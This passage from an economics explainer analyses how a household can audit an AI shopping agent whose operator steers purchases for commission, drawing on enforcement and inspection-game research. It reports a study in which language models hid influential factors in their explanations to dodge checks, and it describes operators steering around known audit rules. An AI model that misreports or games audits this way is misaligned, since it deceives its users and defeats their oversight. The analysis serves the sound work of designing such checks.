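With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the household's deterrent rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. The effect is much larger for weak checks. At a detection rate of 18 percent, the deterrent rate rises from 28 to 62.5 percent. If checks flag honest purchases as often as steered ones, they do not deter steering.

The household would also often punish honest operators. At a checking rate of 12.5 percent, its 25 checks a year should produce two or three false alarms. If it left after each one, it would abandon an honest operator after about five months on average. An operator that expects to lose the household that soon even if it is honest has less future profit at stake, so *F* would also shrink.

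Severe sanctions make each false accusation more harmful. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty allowed and very few audits. Someone who counts the harm to the falsely accused would choose a milder penalty and audit more. People may also think it unfair that a few unlucky offenders are punished heavily while the rest escape. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, find that this concern is also a reason for a higher chance of detection and a lower sanction.

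### Large and small steers

The operator loses the same amount when a household leaves, whether the steer was small or large, so the threat of leaving deters small steers better than large ones. At a checking rate of 10 percent, steering the flight earns the operator $20 and costs it an average of $3. If leaving were the only threat, the household would have to check two thirds of its flights to deter that steer.

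Stigler (1974) illustrates the general problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* with a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5, and so may as well steal $5,000. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for discouraging the more serious of two offences by punishing it more. If the sanction were always 20 times the operator's gain, the same 10 percent rate would deter steering of every size, but the operator would then have to lose $400 if caught steering on the flight.

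The household can partly achieve this by demanding a refund as well as leaving. The total sanction is then $66 for an everyday purchase and $150 for the flight, so the checking rates needed to deter steering are 9 and 27 percent. The household could instead leave only over large steers and ask for refunds on small ones. The operator would then have a reason to avoid large steers, but small steers would pay again unless the household checked every purchase. Polinsky and Shavell note the same conflict in criminal law, where punishing minor offences lightly enough to leave room for heavier punishment of serious ones can fail to deter the minor ones.

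### Certainty, severity and risk

Becker shows that whether the probability or the severity of punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. For a risk-neutral offender, a 10 percent rise in either has the same effect. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to severity, and those who enjoy it respond more to probability. Judges have long observed that probability deters more than severity, which implies that criminals, on balance, like taking risks.

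Polinsky and Shavell explain why risk aversion can weaken the case for rare, severe punishment, even though it makes severe punishment more effective. Some people will offend anyway, and exposing them to a small chance of ruin makes them much worse off without any matching gain in fines. If we count that harm, a lower fine and more frequent checks may be better overall.

An operator with millions of customers should be close to risk-neutral, because occasional losses of $60 average out. It should therefore respond about equally to the certainty and severity of penalties. A scandal that drove away many customers at once would not average out, so an operator that feared one might stop steering at a checking rate below 10 percent.

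### Operators that do not know the checking rate

Offenders respond to the punishment they expect, which may differ from the one they face. An operator that believes the household checks 2 percent of purchases will steer even if the true figure is 20 percent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that keeping audit rates secret can weaken deterrence if people underestimate them. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, find that uncertainty about the chance of being caught also weakens Becker's argument, so lower sanctions and more enforcement may be better.

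A single household may be unable to deter steering by checking its own purchases. The operator may give its agent the same instructions for all its customers, and it learns about checks mainly from refund claims and customers leaving. It will then respond to the average checking rate. Suppose one household in ten checks 10 percent of its purchases and the others check none. The average rate is 1 percent, and a steered purchase earns the operator $3 but costs it an average of 30 cents. The households that check spend 160 minutes a year doing so and deter nothing, unless the operator can identify them and treats them differently.

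Households could solve this by acting together. If 100 of them left each time steering was exposed, the sanction would be $6,000, and an average checking rate of 0.1 percent would be enough to deter it. A group of 1,000 households would need 200 checks a year in total, or one per household every five years. This is Becker's combination of rare checks and a severe sanction, but it does not require a penalty clause.

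### Which is cheapest to raise

A given percentage increase in the checking rate, the detection rate or the sanction has the same effect on a risk-neutral operator, so the household should increase whichever takes the least time or money to raise. Doubling the checking rate from 10 to 20 percent adds 160 minutes of checking a year.

Making each check longer is a poor way to improve detection, because each extra minute detects less than the one before. On the detection curve that Lijo assumes, a 4-minute check exposes 29 percent of steering, an 8-minute check 50 percent and a 16-minute check 75 percent. Deterring steering then takes about 137 minutes a year with 4-minute checks, 160 with 8-minute checks and 213 with 16-minute checks. If every check also takes 3 minutes to set up, the totals are 239, 220 and 253 minutes, so 8-minute checks take the least time of the three.

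Better information is more promising. A list of the options the agent considered could raise the detection rate without lengthening the check, and a tool that cut each check to one minute would reduce the total checking time per year from 160 minutes to 20.

Of the three, the sanction usually takes the least effort to raise, if the household has a way to raise it. A review takes a few minutes to write, and is needed only after a check has exposed something. If the operator expects to lose one more customer because of the review, the household can halve its checking and save 80 minutes a year. Paying monthly and keeping an account with a rival also make the household's threat to leave more believable. The checking rate takes the most effort to raise, but it is the only one of the three that the household can set entirely by itself.

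### When deterrence takes more time than delegation saves

On the original figures, the deterrent checking rate is 10 percent and the break-even rate is 125 percent, so there is plenty of room between them. The household can both deter steering and save time as long as

minutes per check ÷ *d* ≤ minutes saved per purchase × *F* ÷ *g*

The left side is the average checking time needed to expose one steered purchase if every checked purchase is steered. For the household it is 16 minutes, and the limit on the right is 200 minutes.

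If the only sanction is a $6 refund, the limit falls to 20 minutes. The household can still deter steering with 8-minute checks, but it has to check every purchase and keeps only 400 of the 2,000 minutes saved. If each check took 15 minutes at the same detection rate, deterrence would take 3,000 minutes a year. The household would then have to accept some steering, find a stronger sanction or stop delegating.

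A household can be better off accepting some steering even when it can afford to deter it. Polinsky and Shavell find that optimal law enforcement usually leaves some offences undeterred, because preventing them would cost more than it is worth. If the operator would steer only a quarter of purchases when nobody checks, unchecked delegation is worth $500 a year to the household. Deterring that steering is worthwhile only if the checking rate needed to deter it is below 47 percent. If a refund is the only sanction, deterrence would leave the household with $160, so it would do better not to check at all.

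The household can also look for an operator that gains less from steering. If the commission on a steered purchase were $1 instead of $3, the deterrent rate would fall by two-thirds in every case. Checks with a detection rate of 3 percent could then deter steering if the household checked 56 percent of purchases.

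## Keeping up the checks when they find nothing

If the household's checks deter steering, they won't find any. The household spends $64 worth of time a year on 20 checks and finds each time that the agent chose well. After a few months it has good reason to stop checking, and an operator that expects it to stop will go back to steering.

*Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification* (Crescenzi, 2013) describes the same problem for an investor who promises to audit an entrepreneur's reports. If the entrepreneur believes the promise, the reports are truthful. But then the investor knows this and can save the cost of the audit, so the entrepreneur should not have believed the promise. A contract is little help because, as *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) points out, it is extremely difficult to verify that someone who promised random audits is carrying them out.

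Checking often enough to be a deterrent therefore depends on a binding commitment, made in advance, to carry out checks that will not seem worth doing when they are due.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. One player decides whether to break a rule, the other decides whether to inspect, and neither knows the other's choice.

For an everyday purchase, a check costs the household more than it recovers, even if the operator has steered the purchase, so the household never checks and the operator always steers. Delegation then leaves the household $400 a year worse off than shopping by hand, so the household should stop delegating. If the household could bind itself to check one purchase in ten, it would keep $736 a year of the value of delegation, and the operator would keep a customer.

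The $900 flight is different because a check can recover much more than it costs. The table shows what each side gains or loses on average, compared with an honest booking that nobody checks. The figures are based on the airline paying any refund, so exposure costs the operator only the $60 of future profit from the household.

| | Household checks | Household does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator steers** | Household −$48.20, operator −$10 | Household −$90, operator +$20 |
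| **Operator does not steer** | Household −$3.20, operator $0 | Household $0, operator $0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the household is sure to check, the operator will not steer. But if the operator is sure not to steer, the household will not check, and then steering pays again. The only solution is a pair of probabilities at which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

- The household is indifferent when the $3.20 cost of a check equals the chance of steering times the $45 that a check recovers on average. That happens when the operator steers about 7 percent of flights.
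- The operator is indifferent when its $20 gain equals the checking rate times 0.5 times $60. That happens when the household checks 67 percent of flights.

The 7 percent chance can arise without any operator choosing at random. The household faces the same chance if one operator in 14 steers every flight, the rest steer none, and the household cannot tell which kind it has.

At these rates the household loses an average of $6.40 a flight, whether or not it checks. If it could commit to checking slightly more than two thirds of flights, the operator would not steer at all, and the checks would cost the household about $2.13 a flight.

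### The paradox of penalties

If exposure costs the operator $120 instead of $60, the household's checking rate falls from 67 to 33 percent, but the operator still steers 7 percent of flights.

This happens because the household decides whether to check by comparing the cost of a check with the money it recovers, and the sanction affects neither. If the larger sanction made the operator steer less than 7 percent of the time, checks would no longer be worth the time, so the household would stop checking and steering would become profitable again. The household does not benefit from checking less, because its average loss is still $6.40 a flight. With commitment, however, doubling the sanction would halve the cost of deterrence to $1.07 a flight.

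The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in a series of papers, including *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). Becker's analysis treats the chance of detection as fixed, but in the inspection game the inspector responds to the offender. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the same kind of equilibrium when one AI system does a task and another decides whether to audit it.

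Cheaper checks reduce steering in this game. If a tool shortened the check on the flight to one minute, worth 40 cents, the operator would steer less than 1 percent of flights. For everyday purchases, the same tool would reduce steering from 100 percent to 13 percent.

The paradox also holds only above a minimum sanction. If exposure costs the operator less than $40, steering the flight is profitable even when the household always checks. Raising the sanction from $30 to $60 would therefore cut steering from 100 percent to 7 percent, but raising it further would have no effect.

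Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, some of them could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Others could pay 5 points to inspect a participant and received 10 if they found a theft. The punishment for a detected theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest.

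In theory, the harsher punishment should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. In the sessions where punishment rose halfway through, theft in a typical round fell from 54–66 percent to 33–46 percent. Inspections fell too, but much less than predicted, from around half to around a third. Theft was also lower under the harsher punishment in sessions where it came first. Simulated players whose decisions were about half random behaved much like the participants. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are not fully rational.

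An operator can analyse thousands of purchases, so it is probably closer to the theory's rational player than these participants were. The household may be further from it, which could help the household, because a habit of checking can serve as a commitment. If the household checks half of its flights out of habit, whatever the sanction, then steering a flight costs the operator an average of $15 when the sanction is $60 and $30 when it is $120. The operator gains $20 from steering, so only the larger sanction deters it.

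Others object to the game itself. According to Rauhut and Junker, one critic thinks the game is too simple because the offender and the inspector could make a deal. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mainly from British criminal justice and concludes that harsher punishment may affect offending after all. In that version, rewards for obeying the law reduce offending more reliably than harsher punishment does.

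### Binding the household to its checks

One solution is to make checks profitable. Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997) shows that when a principal cannot commit to auditing, the contract has to motivate the principal to audit as well as the agent to comply. Audits are then more frequent than they would be if the principal could commit, and some non-compliance remains.

The household could apply this idea by staying with the operator and asking for $60 for each everyday purchase that a check shows to be steered. The sanction is the same as before, but the household now receives the money. Checking a steered purchase brings in an average of $33, including the refund, so checking is worth its cost once the chance of steering exceeds about 10 percent. Steering would settle at that level, and delegation would be worth $684 a year, not far below the $736 possible with commitment. The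 drawback, as with deposits, is that the household would have an incentive to make false accusations.

Alternatively, software could decide which purchases the household must check. It could draw one purchase in ten at random and block new orders until the household has recorded a review. The draw should happen after the purchase, and the operator should not run it, because an operator that knew which purchases would be drawn could steer all the others. The draw should also happen before the household looks at the purchase. Otherwise the household may decide that the purchase looks fine and skip the check.

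Pollrich's solution also withholds information from whoever decides on audits. In his model, a buyer wants to know a producer's costs, but has no reason to audit a producer that has already revealed them. The producer therefore reports its costs to a mediator, who picks a contract partly at random. The buyer sees the contract but not the report, so it is still unsure enough about the costs for an audit to be worthwhile.

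A fixed yearly quota is easier to verify than a probability. Anyone can count whether a household has made 20 checks, but a household that claims to check each purchase with a 10 percent chance can blame a year with few checks on luck. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a government that can commit only to totals like this because the public cannot verify in detail how it allocates tax audits. They show that such a government can do as well as one with full commitment by handing the audits to a manager whose pay depends only on the totals.

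A household could similarly buy 20 checks in advance from an independent reviewer, so that skipping them later would save nothing. The household should fix the number of checks rather than let the reviewer decide how much checking is worthwhile, because the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment usually looked up nothing when it expected few errors.

A paid reviewer can create two new problems:

- **The reviewer may not do the work.** When almost every honest report says "no steering found", a reviewer can write the same report without looking. The household can test for this by including an item that it deliberately overpaid for.
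- **The operator may pay the reviewer to keep quiet.** Steering every purchase earns the operator $600 a year from this household, more than nine times the $64 that the checks cost.

Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) proposes paying auditors more than they could earn elsewhere and revoking the licences of those who help taxpayers cheat. In the paper's model, these measures keep taxpayers honest at a low audit rate. A single household cannot license reviewers, but a consumer organisation could award a large contract that a reviewer would not want to lose.

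An organisation could also show the operator that it is committed to checking. A household's private decision to keep checking doesn't deter the operator, because the operator responds to the checking rate it expects. The group of 1,000 households in the previous section needed 200 checks a year in total, so at $3.20 a check, a published quota of that size would cost each household 64 cents a year.

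### Checking more after a failure

The checking rate can vary. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. He proposed that regulators inspect firms more often after a violation and less often after a clean record. A closely watched firm then has an extra reason to comply, because complying gets it back to lighter treatment.

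Suppose the household has no rival agent to move to, and its only sanction is a $6 refund paid by the operator. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that checks expose all steering. At a constant rate, it would have to check half of its everyday purchases to deter steering. Under Harrington's scheme, it could instead use two rates:

- It normally checks 5 percent of purchases.
- When a check exposes steering, it switches to 30 percent. After each clean check at that rate, it has a one-in-four chance of returning to 5 percent.

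An operator earns more if it stops steering whenever the rate is high. It then makes 60 percent of its purchases at the low rate, where steering earns it $2.70 each time, for an average of $1.62 over all purchases. An operator that always steers can never return to the low rate. At the higher rate, a steered purchase gains it $3 and costs it an average of $1.80, so it earns only $1.20 a purchase in the long run.

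Under Harrington's scheme, the household gets 80 honest purchases out of 200 with 30 checks a year, and delegating leaves it $20 a year better off than shopping by hand. If it made the same number of checks at a constant rate of 15 percent, they would deter nothing, and delegating would leave it $316 a year worse off.

However, the household would do far better to check half of its purchases all the time. That would cost $320 and stop all steering, so delegation would be worth $480. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that escalation has no advantage when the goal is full compliance. A firm that always complies loses nothing under stricter treatment, so the penalties under light treatment must be enough to deter it. Escalation is useful mainly to an inspector that cannot deter all violations, such as a regulator with too few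 staff.

The scheme also depends on accurate checks. If checks missed half of all steering, a steered purchase could pass one and return the operator to the lower rate. With the rates above, the operator would then steer all the time, even if the sanction doubled to $12 to compensate. The household could require several clean checks in a row before lowering the rate. False alarms cause the opposite problem. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) discusses a stricter scheme with a third group, for habitual offenders, that nobody can leave. If inspections sometimes report violations that did not happen, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

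Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's idea on 114 students. In the lenient group, participants faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. A detected violation moved them to the strict group, where the chance was 50 percent and the fine was 300. In the most informative case, compliance cost 200, more than the 150 that a violator in the strict group would pay in fines on average. Participants in the strict group broke the rule 37 percent of the time when a clean inspection gave them a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group, and 49 percent of the time when that chance was 10 percent.

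The prospect of lighter treatment therefore reduced violations, but by much less than the fall from 100 percent to 0 that Harrington's model predicts. Participants in the lenient group broke the rule almost nine times out of ten, while the model predicts that they always would.

Friesen finds a version of the scheme that needs fewer inspections. Harrington's regulator has to inspect firms in the lenient group to find violators, but Friesen's moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the rest. In the household example, starting a strict period with a 5 percent chance after each purchase would cut checks from 30 to 24 a year without increasing steering. This method cannot achieve high compliance when compliance is expensive. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, warns that Harrington's own results may not hold when the regulator does not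 know firms' compliance costs. A household has the same problem because it can only guess what the operator gains from steering.

Regulators do use escalation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on repeat air polluters and designates them as high-priority violators. A household faces two obstacles. It must tell the operator which checking rate applies, and it must keep checking when it is most tempted to stop, because the operator behaves while the rate is high and all 24 checks made at that rate find nothing.

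### Random or regular checks

A household that finds random checks hard to keep up might prefer a fixed routine, such as checking every tenth purchase. But an operator that works out the routine can steer the nine that go unchecked.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out when inspections should be random and when they should be periodic. In their model, a firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Effort makes high quality more likely, and quality tends to persist. A regulator pays for inspections and publishes the results.

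If the regulator's only aim is to keep the firm working, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment however recent the last inspection was. Under a regular schedule, the firm has the least reason to work just after an inspection, so inspections have to be frequent enough to motivate it even then. Random inspections keep the firm's motivation constant, so fewer are needed. If effort costs the firm half of what it would gain if an inspection followed immediately, the formulas of Varas and colleagues imply that random inspections can be 31 percent less frequent than regular ones.

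If the regulator only wants to learn about a firm's quality and doesn't need to motivate it, regular inspections are better than random ones. An inspection soon after the last one reveals little, because quality has had little time to change. When the regulator wants both to learn and to motivate, the best policy may combine regular and random inspections. Under that policy, the regulator leaves each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, then inspects a share of the firms whose period has ended and moves the others into a pool for random inspections.

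For purchases, this suggests random checks for steering and regular reviews for honest errors. The operator decides whether to steer each purchase separately, so a period without checks would invite steering. Honest errors do not respond to incentives, so if the agent tends to order the wrong size of water filter, a review every three months will find the problem as well as a surprise check would.

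Ball et al. (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that when a worker may shirk on a long project, random inspections are better if the worker's effort mainly delays failures, and regular ones are better if it mainly brings success sooner.

Regular checks do have the advantage that other people can see when someone skips one. Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator keeps its promises. They note that an ongoing relationship can easily enforce this when inspections have fixed dates, because the firm can stop making an effort if the regulator misses one. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspector also relies on the other side to report its own violations, and regular inspections achieve the greatest possible compliance.

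The household can review purchases on a fixed date and still choose them at random. On the first of each month, it could draw one in ten of the previous month's purchases and review them. A reviewer or another member of the household would notice if the review were missed, but the operator would not know at the time of any purchase whether it would be drawn. Knowing the date would not let the operator prepare, as a restaurant can by cleaning its kitchen the day before an inspection, because the purchases would already be finished.

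Evidence from tax experiments also favours checking past behaviour. Cason and Gangadharan describe a study in which participants caught cheating faced audits of either their earlier returns or their next ones. Compliance was lower when the extra audits covered only future returns, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for two rounds. The household could likewise review the month's other purchases whenever a check exposes steering. It would need a record of what other sellers charged on the day of each purchase, since those prices may change before the review.

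## Which purchases to check

The deterrent rate of 10 percent is based on a price of $60 for each of the household's 200 everyday purchases. In practice prices vary, and the operator gains more from steering an expensive purchase than a cheap one. Suppose 180 of the purchases cost $40 and 20 cost $240, which keeps the average at $60. As before, steering adds a tenth to the price and earns the operator half of that increase, the sanction is $60, and the detection rate is 50 percent.

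| | Cheap purchases | Expensive purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 180 | 20 |
| Price | $40 | $240 |
| Extra cost to the household if steered | $4 | $24 |
| Operator's gain if steered | $2 | $12 |
| Deterrent checking rate | 6.7% | 40% |
| Checks needed a year | 12 | 8 |

Twenty checks a year are still enough, but only if 12 fall on cheap purchases and 8 on expensive ones. If every purchase has the same chance of a check, about 18 will fall on cheap purchases and 2 on expensive ones. The operator will then steer all the expensive purchases, which costs the household $480 a year.

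### A price threshold

Economists call it "costly state verification" when one side knows the facts and the other can learn them only at a cost. The standard model comes from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In it, a borrower's income varies, and only the borrower sees it unless someone pays to verify it. Borrower and lender agree in advance how much the borrower will pay at each level of income, and which levels they will verify.

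Without verification, the payment has to be a fixed sum. If it depended on the income the borrower reported, the borrower would always report whichever income required the smallest payment. Townsend shows that the best contract requires verification only when income is below a threshold. This is much like an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either repays a fixed amount or declares bankruptcy and lets the lender inspect the accounts. He assumes that the contract binds both sides, that verification is always accurate, and that the decision to verify is not random.

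A borrower gains by claiming that income was low, while an operator gains by claiming that the price had to be high. Each purchase is an implicit report that no cheaper option was adequate. Townsend's rule therefore suggests that the household should verify reports above a price threshold and accept the rest.

With a threshold of $100, the household would check all 20 expensive purchases and none of the cheap ones. That deters steering on the expensive purchases, but the operator can safely steer the other 180, which costs the household $720 a year. In this example, the threshold does worse than giving every purchase the same chance of being checked.

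A known threshold also gives the operator a reason to steer purchases to prices just below it. The agent could replace an $85 kettle with a $99 one, or split a $240 order into three orders of $80. Tax offices face the same problem. If they audit only people who report incomes below a threshold, anyone who cheats will report exactly the threshold, and the audits will catch nobody. Keeping the threshold secret helps only until the operator works it out from the purchases that lead to refund claims.

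### Random checks and rewards for honesty

A 40 percent chance of a check is enough to deter steering on expensive purchases, so instead of checking every one, the household can move 12 of the 20 checks to the cheap purchases and stop steering there too. More generally, Townsend found that random verification can be better for both sides than the best fixed rule, which he considered a major criticism of fixed rules.

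Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, work out efficient rules for a collector, such as a tax office, that takes money from people whose wealth it doesn't know. In their model, both sides care only about the average amount of money they end up with. The collector can charge different amounts before and after an audit, but it can punish only by taking money and can never pay out more than it took. Under efficient rules, people who report more wealth pay more at first and are audited less often. In general, audits are random and people get some money back after one.

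A rule is efficient here if no other rule raises at least as much from everyone with fewer audits. According to *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025), a fixed threshold can be efficient only if the collector takes everything from people whose wealth is below the threshold and the same flat sum from everyone above it.

Kattwinkel and Preusser also explain why refunds should go to people whom an audit has shown to be honest. If the collector gave refunds to people it had not audited, liars who escaped an audit would get them too. A refund that depends on passing an audit does not make lying more attractive, so the collector should use this kind as much as it can before offering any other.

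Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png reached the same two conclusions in 1989 for a government redistributing income and for an insurer paying claims. They too assumed that audits reveal the truth and that the auditor sticks to the plan. Border was cautious about applying his model to real taxes and called it "an extremely polar case" in the Los Angeles Times' *Reward for Truth on a 1040 Could Pay, Study Finds* (1986).

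Rewards are most useful to a household with weak sanctions. In the original example, where every purchase costs $60 and the only sanction is a $6 refund, the household has to check all 200 purchases. If the operator also charges a $3 service fee per purchase, the household could withhold the fee and instead pay $6 whenever a check finds no steering. If it checks half of its purchases, an honest operator still earns an average of $3 per purchase. An operator caught steering now loses $12, the refund plus the missed reward, so the deterrent rate falls from 100 to 50 percent. This saves the household 100 checks a year, or $320 worth of its time.

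However, each clean check now costs the household $6 in addition to taking 8 minutes, which gives it more reason to skip checks or make false accusations.

Random checks can also lose their advantage when the checks are sometimes wrong. In *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, Duncan and Nolan (2017) model a lender whose audits sometimes contradict a borrower's honest report. Rare audits deter lying only if the penalties are large, and a borrower who dislikes risk will not want to face a large penalty after reporting honestly. The best contract often sets smaller penalties and has the lender audit the worst reports every time, which is similar to Townsend's threshold. This problem matters less for a large operator, which is close to risk-neutral.

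### A spending cap with checks on request

Unlike a taxpayer, who always wants to pay less, an agent partly agrees with the household it buys for. Sometimes the expensive product is the right one, and the household wants the agent to buy it. Halac and Yared (2016) study this kind of delegation in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. Their agent knows better than the principal how much spending is needed, but wants to spend somewhat more than the principal does. In their model, the two cannot pay or fine each other, and audits reveal how much spending is needed but are not assigned at random.

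If audits are impossible, the best rule under fairly general conditions is a plain spending limit. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agent spends freely up to the cap and can ask for an audit if it needs much more. If the audit confirms the need, the agent may spend the amount that is best for the principal. An agent that needs only slightly more than the cap spends only up to the cap. Auditing every purchase is never the best rule, however cheap audits are.

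The escape clause lets the principal set a lower cap, because the cap no longer has to leave room for rare large needs. Companies use similar rules for their divisions' budgets, and governments use them for deficits. Germany's fiscal rule, for example, has an exception for natural disasters and other emergencies outside the government's control.

If audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only medium-sized requests and approve the largest without an audit. This policy is hard to maintain because the principal must stick to decisions that will look wasteful when the time comes. Halac and Yared find that a principal who can't make such commitments should use the escape clause whenever audits are worthwhile at all.

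Suppose the household's cap is $100. Under a plain spending limit, the household would have to shop for the 20 expensive items itself and would lose the 10 minutes that delegation saves on each, worth $80 a year in total. With an escape clause, the agent proposes each of these purchases and the household spends 8 minutes checking it, at a total cost of $64 a year. If a check took 15 minutes, the total would be $120 and the plain limit would be better. Checking before payment also lets the household refuse a steered purchase instead of claiming a refund.

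Neither rule stops the operator from steering the 180 purchases that fall below the cap. Checking twelve of them at random would stop it, for another $38 worth of time.

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study a similar problem in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, where the best rule uses random audits. A regulator shares out something that every firm wants more of, such as carbon permits, and can audit only a fixed number of firms. Firms that request little receive a basic amount with no risk of an audit. Firms that request more enter a lottery for audits, and their chance of being drawn rises with the size of the request. An audited firm receives its full request if it was honest and nothing if it lied, while an unaudited firm in the lottery receives less than it requested. An honest firm in the lottery therefore benefits from being audited. A household could apply this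 rule to a grocery budget, but not to a single item such as a washing machine, because the rule sometimes grants only part of a request.

The rule also makes every lie equally attractive. If one lie were less attractive than the others, the regulator would be using more audits on it than necessary and could move the extra ones elsewhere. The household's 12 and 8 checks follow the same principle, because they leave the operator no profit from steering either cheap or expensive purchases.

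### Ways to choose the 20 checks

The table compares three rules for choosing the household's 20 checks. The overcharges are before any refunds.

| Rule | Checks on cheap purchases | Checks on expensive purchases | Purchases that it pays to steer | Overcharges a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance | 18 | 2 | Expensive | $480 |
| Everything above $100 | 0 | 20 | Cheap | $720 |
| Chance proportional to price | 12 | 8 | None | $0 |

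The household can make each purchase's chance of a check proportional to its price. It spends $12,000 a year, or $600 per check, so the chance is the price divided by $600. Anything above $600, such as the $900 flight, always gets a check. Splitting an order does not help the operator, since three $80 orders get as many checks on average as one $240 order. Ideally, the chance should be proportional to the operator's gain rather than the price. If the household knows that an operator earns 15 percent on insurance and 2 percent on groceries, it should check insurance much more often than it would based on price alone.

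**Draws by category.** If the household draws 20 purchases from the whole year with equal chances, there is an 11 percent chance that none of them will be expensive. It can avoid this by drawing 8 from the expensive purchases and 12 from the cheap ones. It could also draw from categories such as travel, appliances and groceries.

Checking purchases that look suspicious, such as those priced well above what other shops charge, can expose more steered purchases than checking the same number at random. Suppose the operator steers a quarter of purchases whatever the household does. If the household checked 20 purchases at random, about 5 would be steered and it would expose 2 or 3 of them. If it used warning signs to choose the 20, and 15 were steered, it would expose 7 or 8.

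However, an operator that learns the warning signs can steer purchases without triggering them. Only the random checks then deter it, so they must reach the deterrent rate on their own. The household should make all 20 of its random checks and treat any checks based on suspicion as extra. Those extra checks still help recover money and find honest errors.

### Checks that follow the agent's own disclosures

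One obvious warning sign is the agent disclosing that the operator earns a commission on a product. But if the household checks those purchases more often, the operator has a reason to stop disclosing commissions.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in AI models' explanations of their answers. A model answers a question and reports how much each part of the input influenced the answer. A checker then changes some of those parts, one at a time, to see whether the answer changes. The model loses points for any gap between its report and the result. Because the checker runs only a few trials per part, even an accurate report loses some points by chance. If the checker concentrates on the parts the model called important, the model can avoid losing points by calling nothing important.

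The researchers calculated what a perfectly rational reporter would do in 4,000 cases. When its reports determined what was checked, the reporter gave 36.9 percent of the factors an importance of zero when they did matter. When checks were chosen without using its reports, it was always truthful. Choosing just 10 percent of the checks this way was enough to make about 98 percent of reporting truthful. Paying a bonus for each reported factor led the reporter to exaggerate factors that did not matter.

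Zhang and colleagues also tested five language models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. When the instructions listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models almost always hid factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. The choice of rule affected their reports much less when the instructions described only the rule. Current models may therefore not work out such a strategy on their own, but an operator can do it for them.

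The household must check purchases without a disclosure at the full deterrent rates of 6.7 and 40 percent. Giving them ten percent of its checks would not be enough. In the study, the only benefit of hiding a factor was fewer checks, so a small risk outweighed it, but an operator that hides a commission also keeps its gain from steering. The household can also encourage disclosure by punishing a hidden commission more severely than a disclosed one.

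### Operators that know who checks

An operator may learn which customers check. It sees their refund claims and complaints, and perhaps also when they reopen an old order or ask which other products the agent considered. It could then serve those customers honestly and steer everyone else's purchases.

Checks by a few households do not deter an operator that treats all its customers alike. If the operator recognises the households that check, each of them avoids up to $1,200 a year in overcharges for $64 worth of time, but the other households get no protection.

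A consumer organisation that relies on reports from its keenest members to learn how an operator treats customers in general might wrongly conclude that the operator is honest. The organisation would do better to choose households at random and collect purchase records from all its members automatically, so that asking for a record does not reveal who is checking.

### Concentrating checks when there are too few

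If the household can manage only 10 checks a year, halving both checking rates would deter nothing, and the household would still lose $1,200 to overcharges. It could instead use 8 checks on the expensive purchases and 2 on a group of 30 cheap ones, such as cleaning products, and tell the operator which groups it is checking. The operator would have no reason to steer purchases in those groups, and overcharges would fall to $600. The household should announce the groups and the checking rates, but not which purchases it will check.

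*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies the same reasoning to speeding and school exams. If there are too few police to deter speeding on every road, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed everywhere. Announcing the location at least slows them down there. Similarly, for students who find learning difficult, a small chance that a topic will be on the exam may not be worth the effort of studying it, so the school should announce exactly what the exam will cover.

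Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, explain in a similar way why police announce crackdowns on groups that are no more likely than others to break the law. An earlier version of the paper, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (2005), gives an example with 100 people. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but cannot tell who is in which half. If they check at random, all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. But if half the population has brown eyes, the police can announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. Then only the 25 potential offenders with other eye colours commit crimes.

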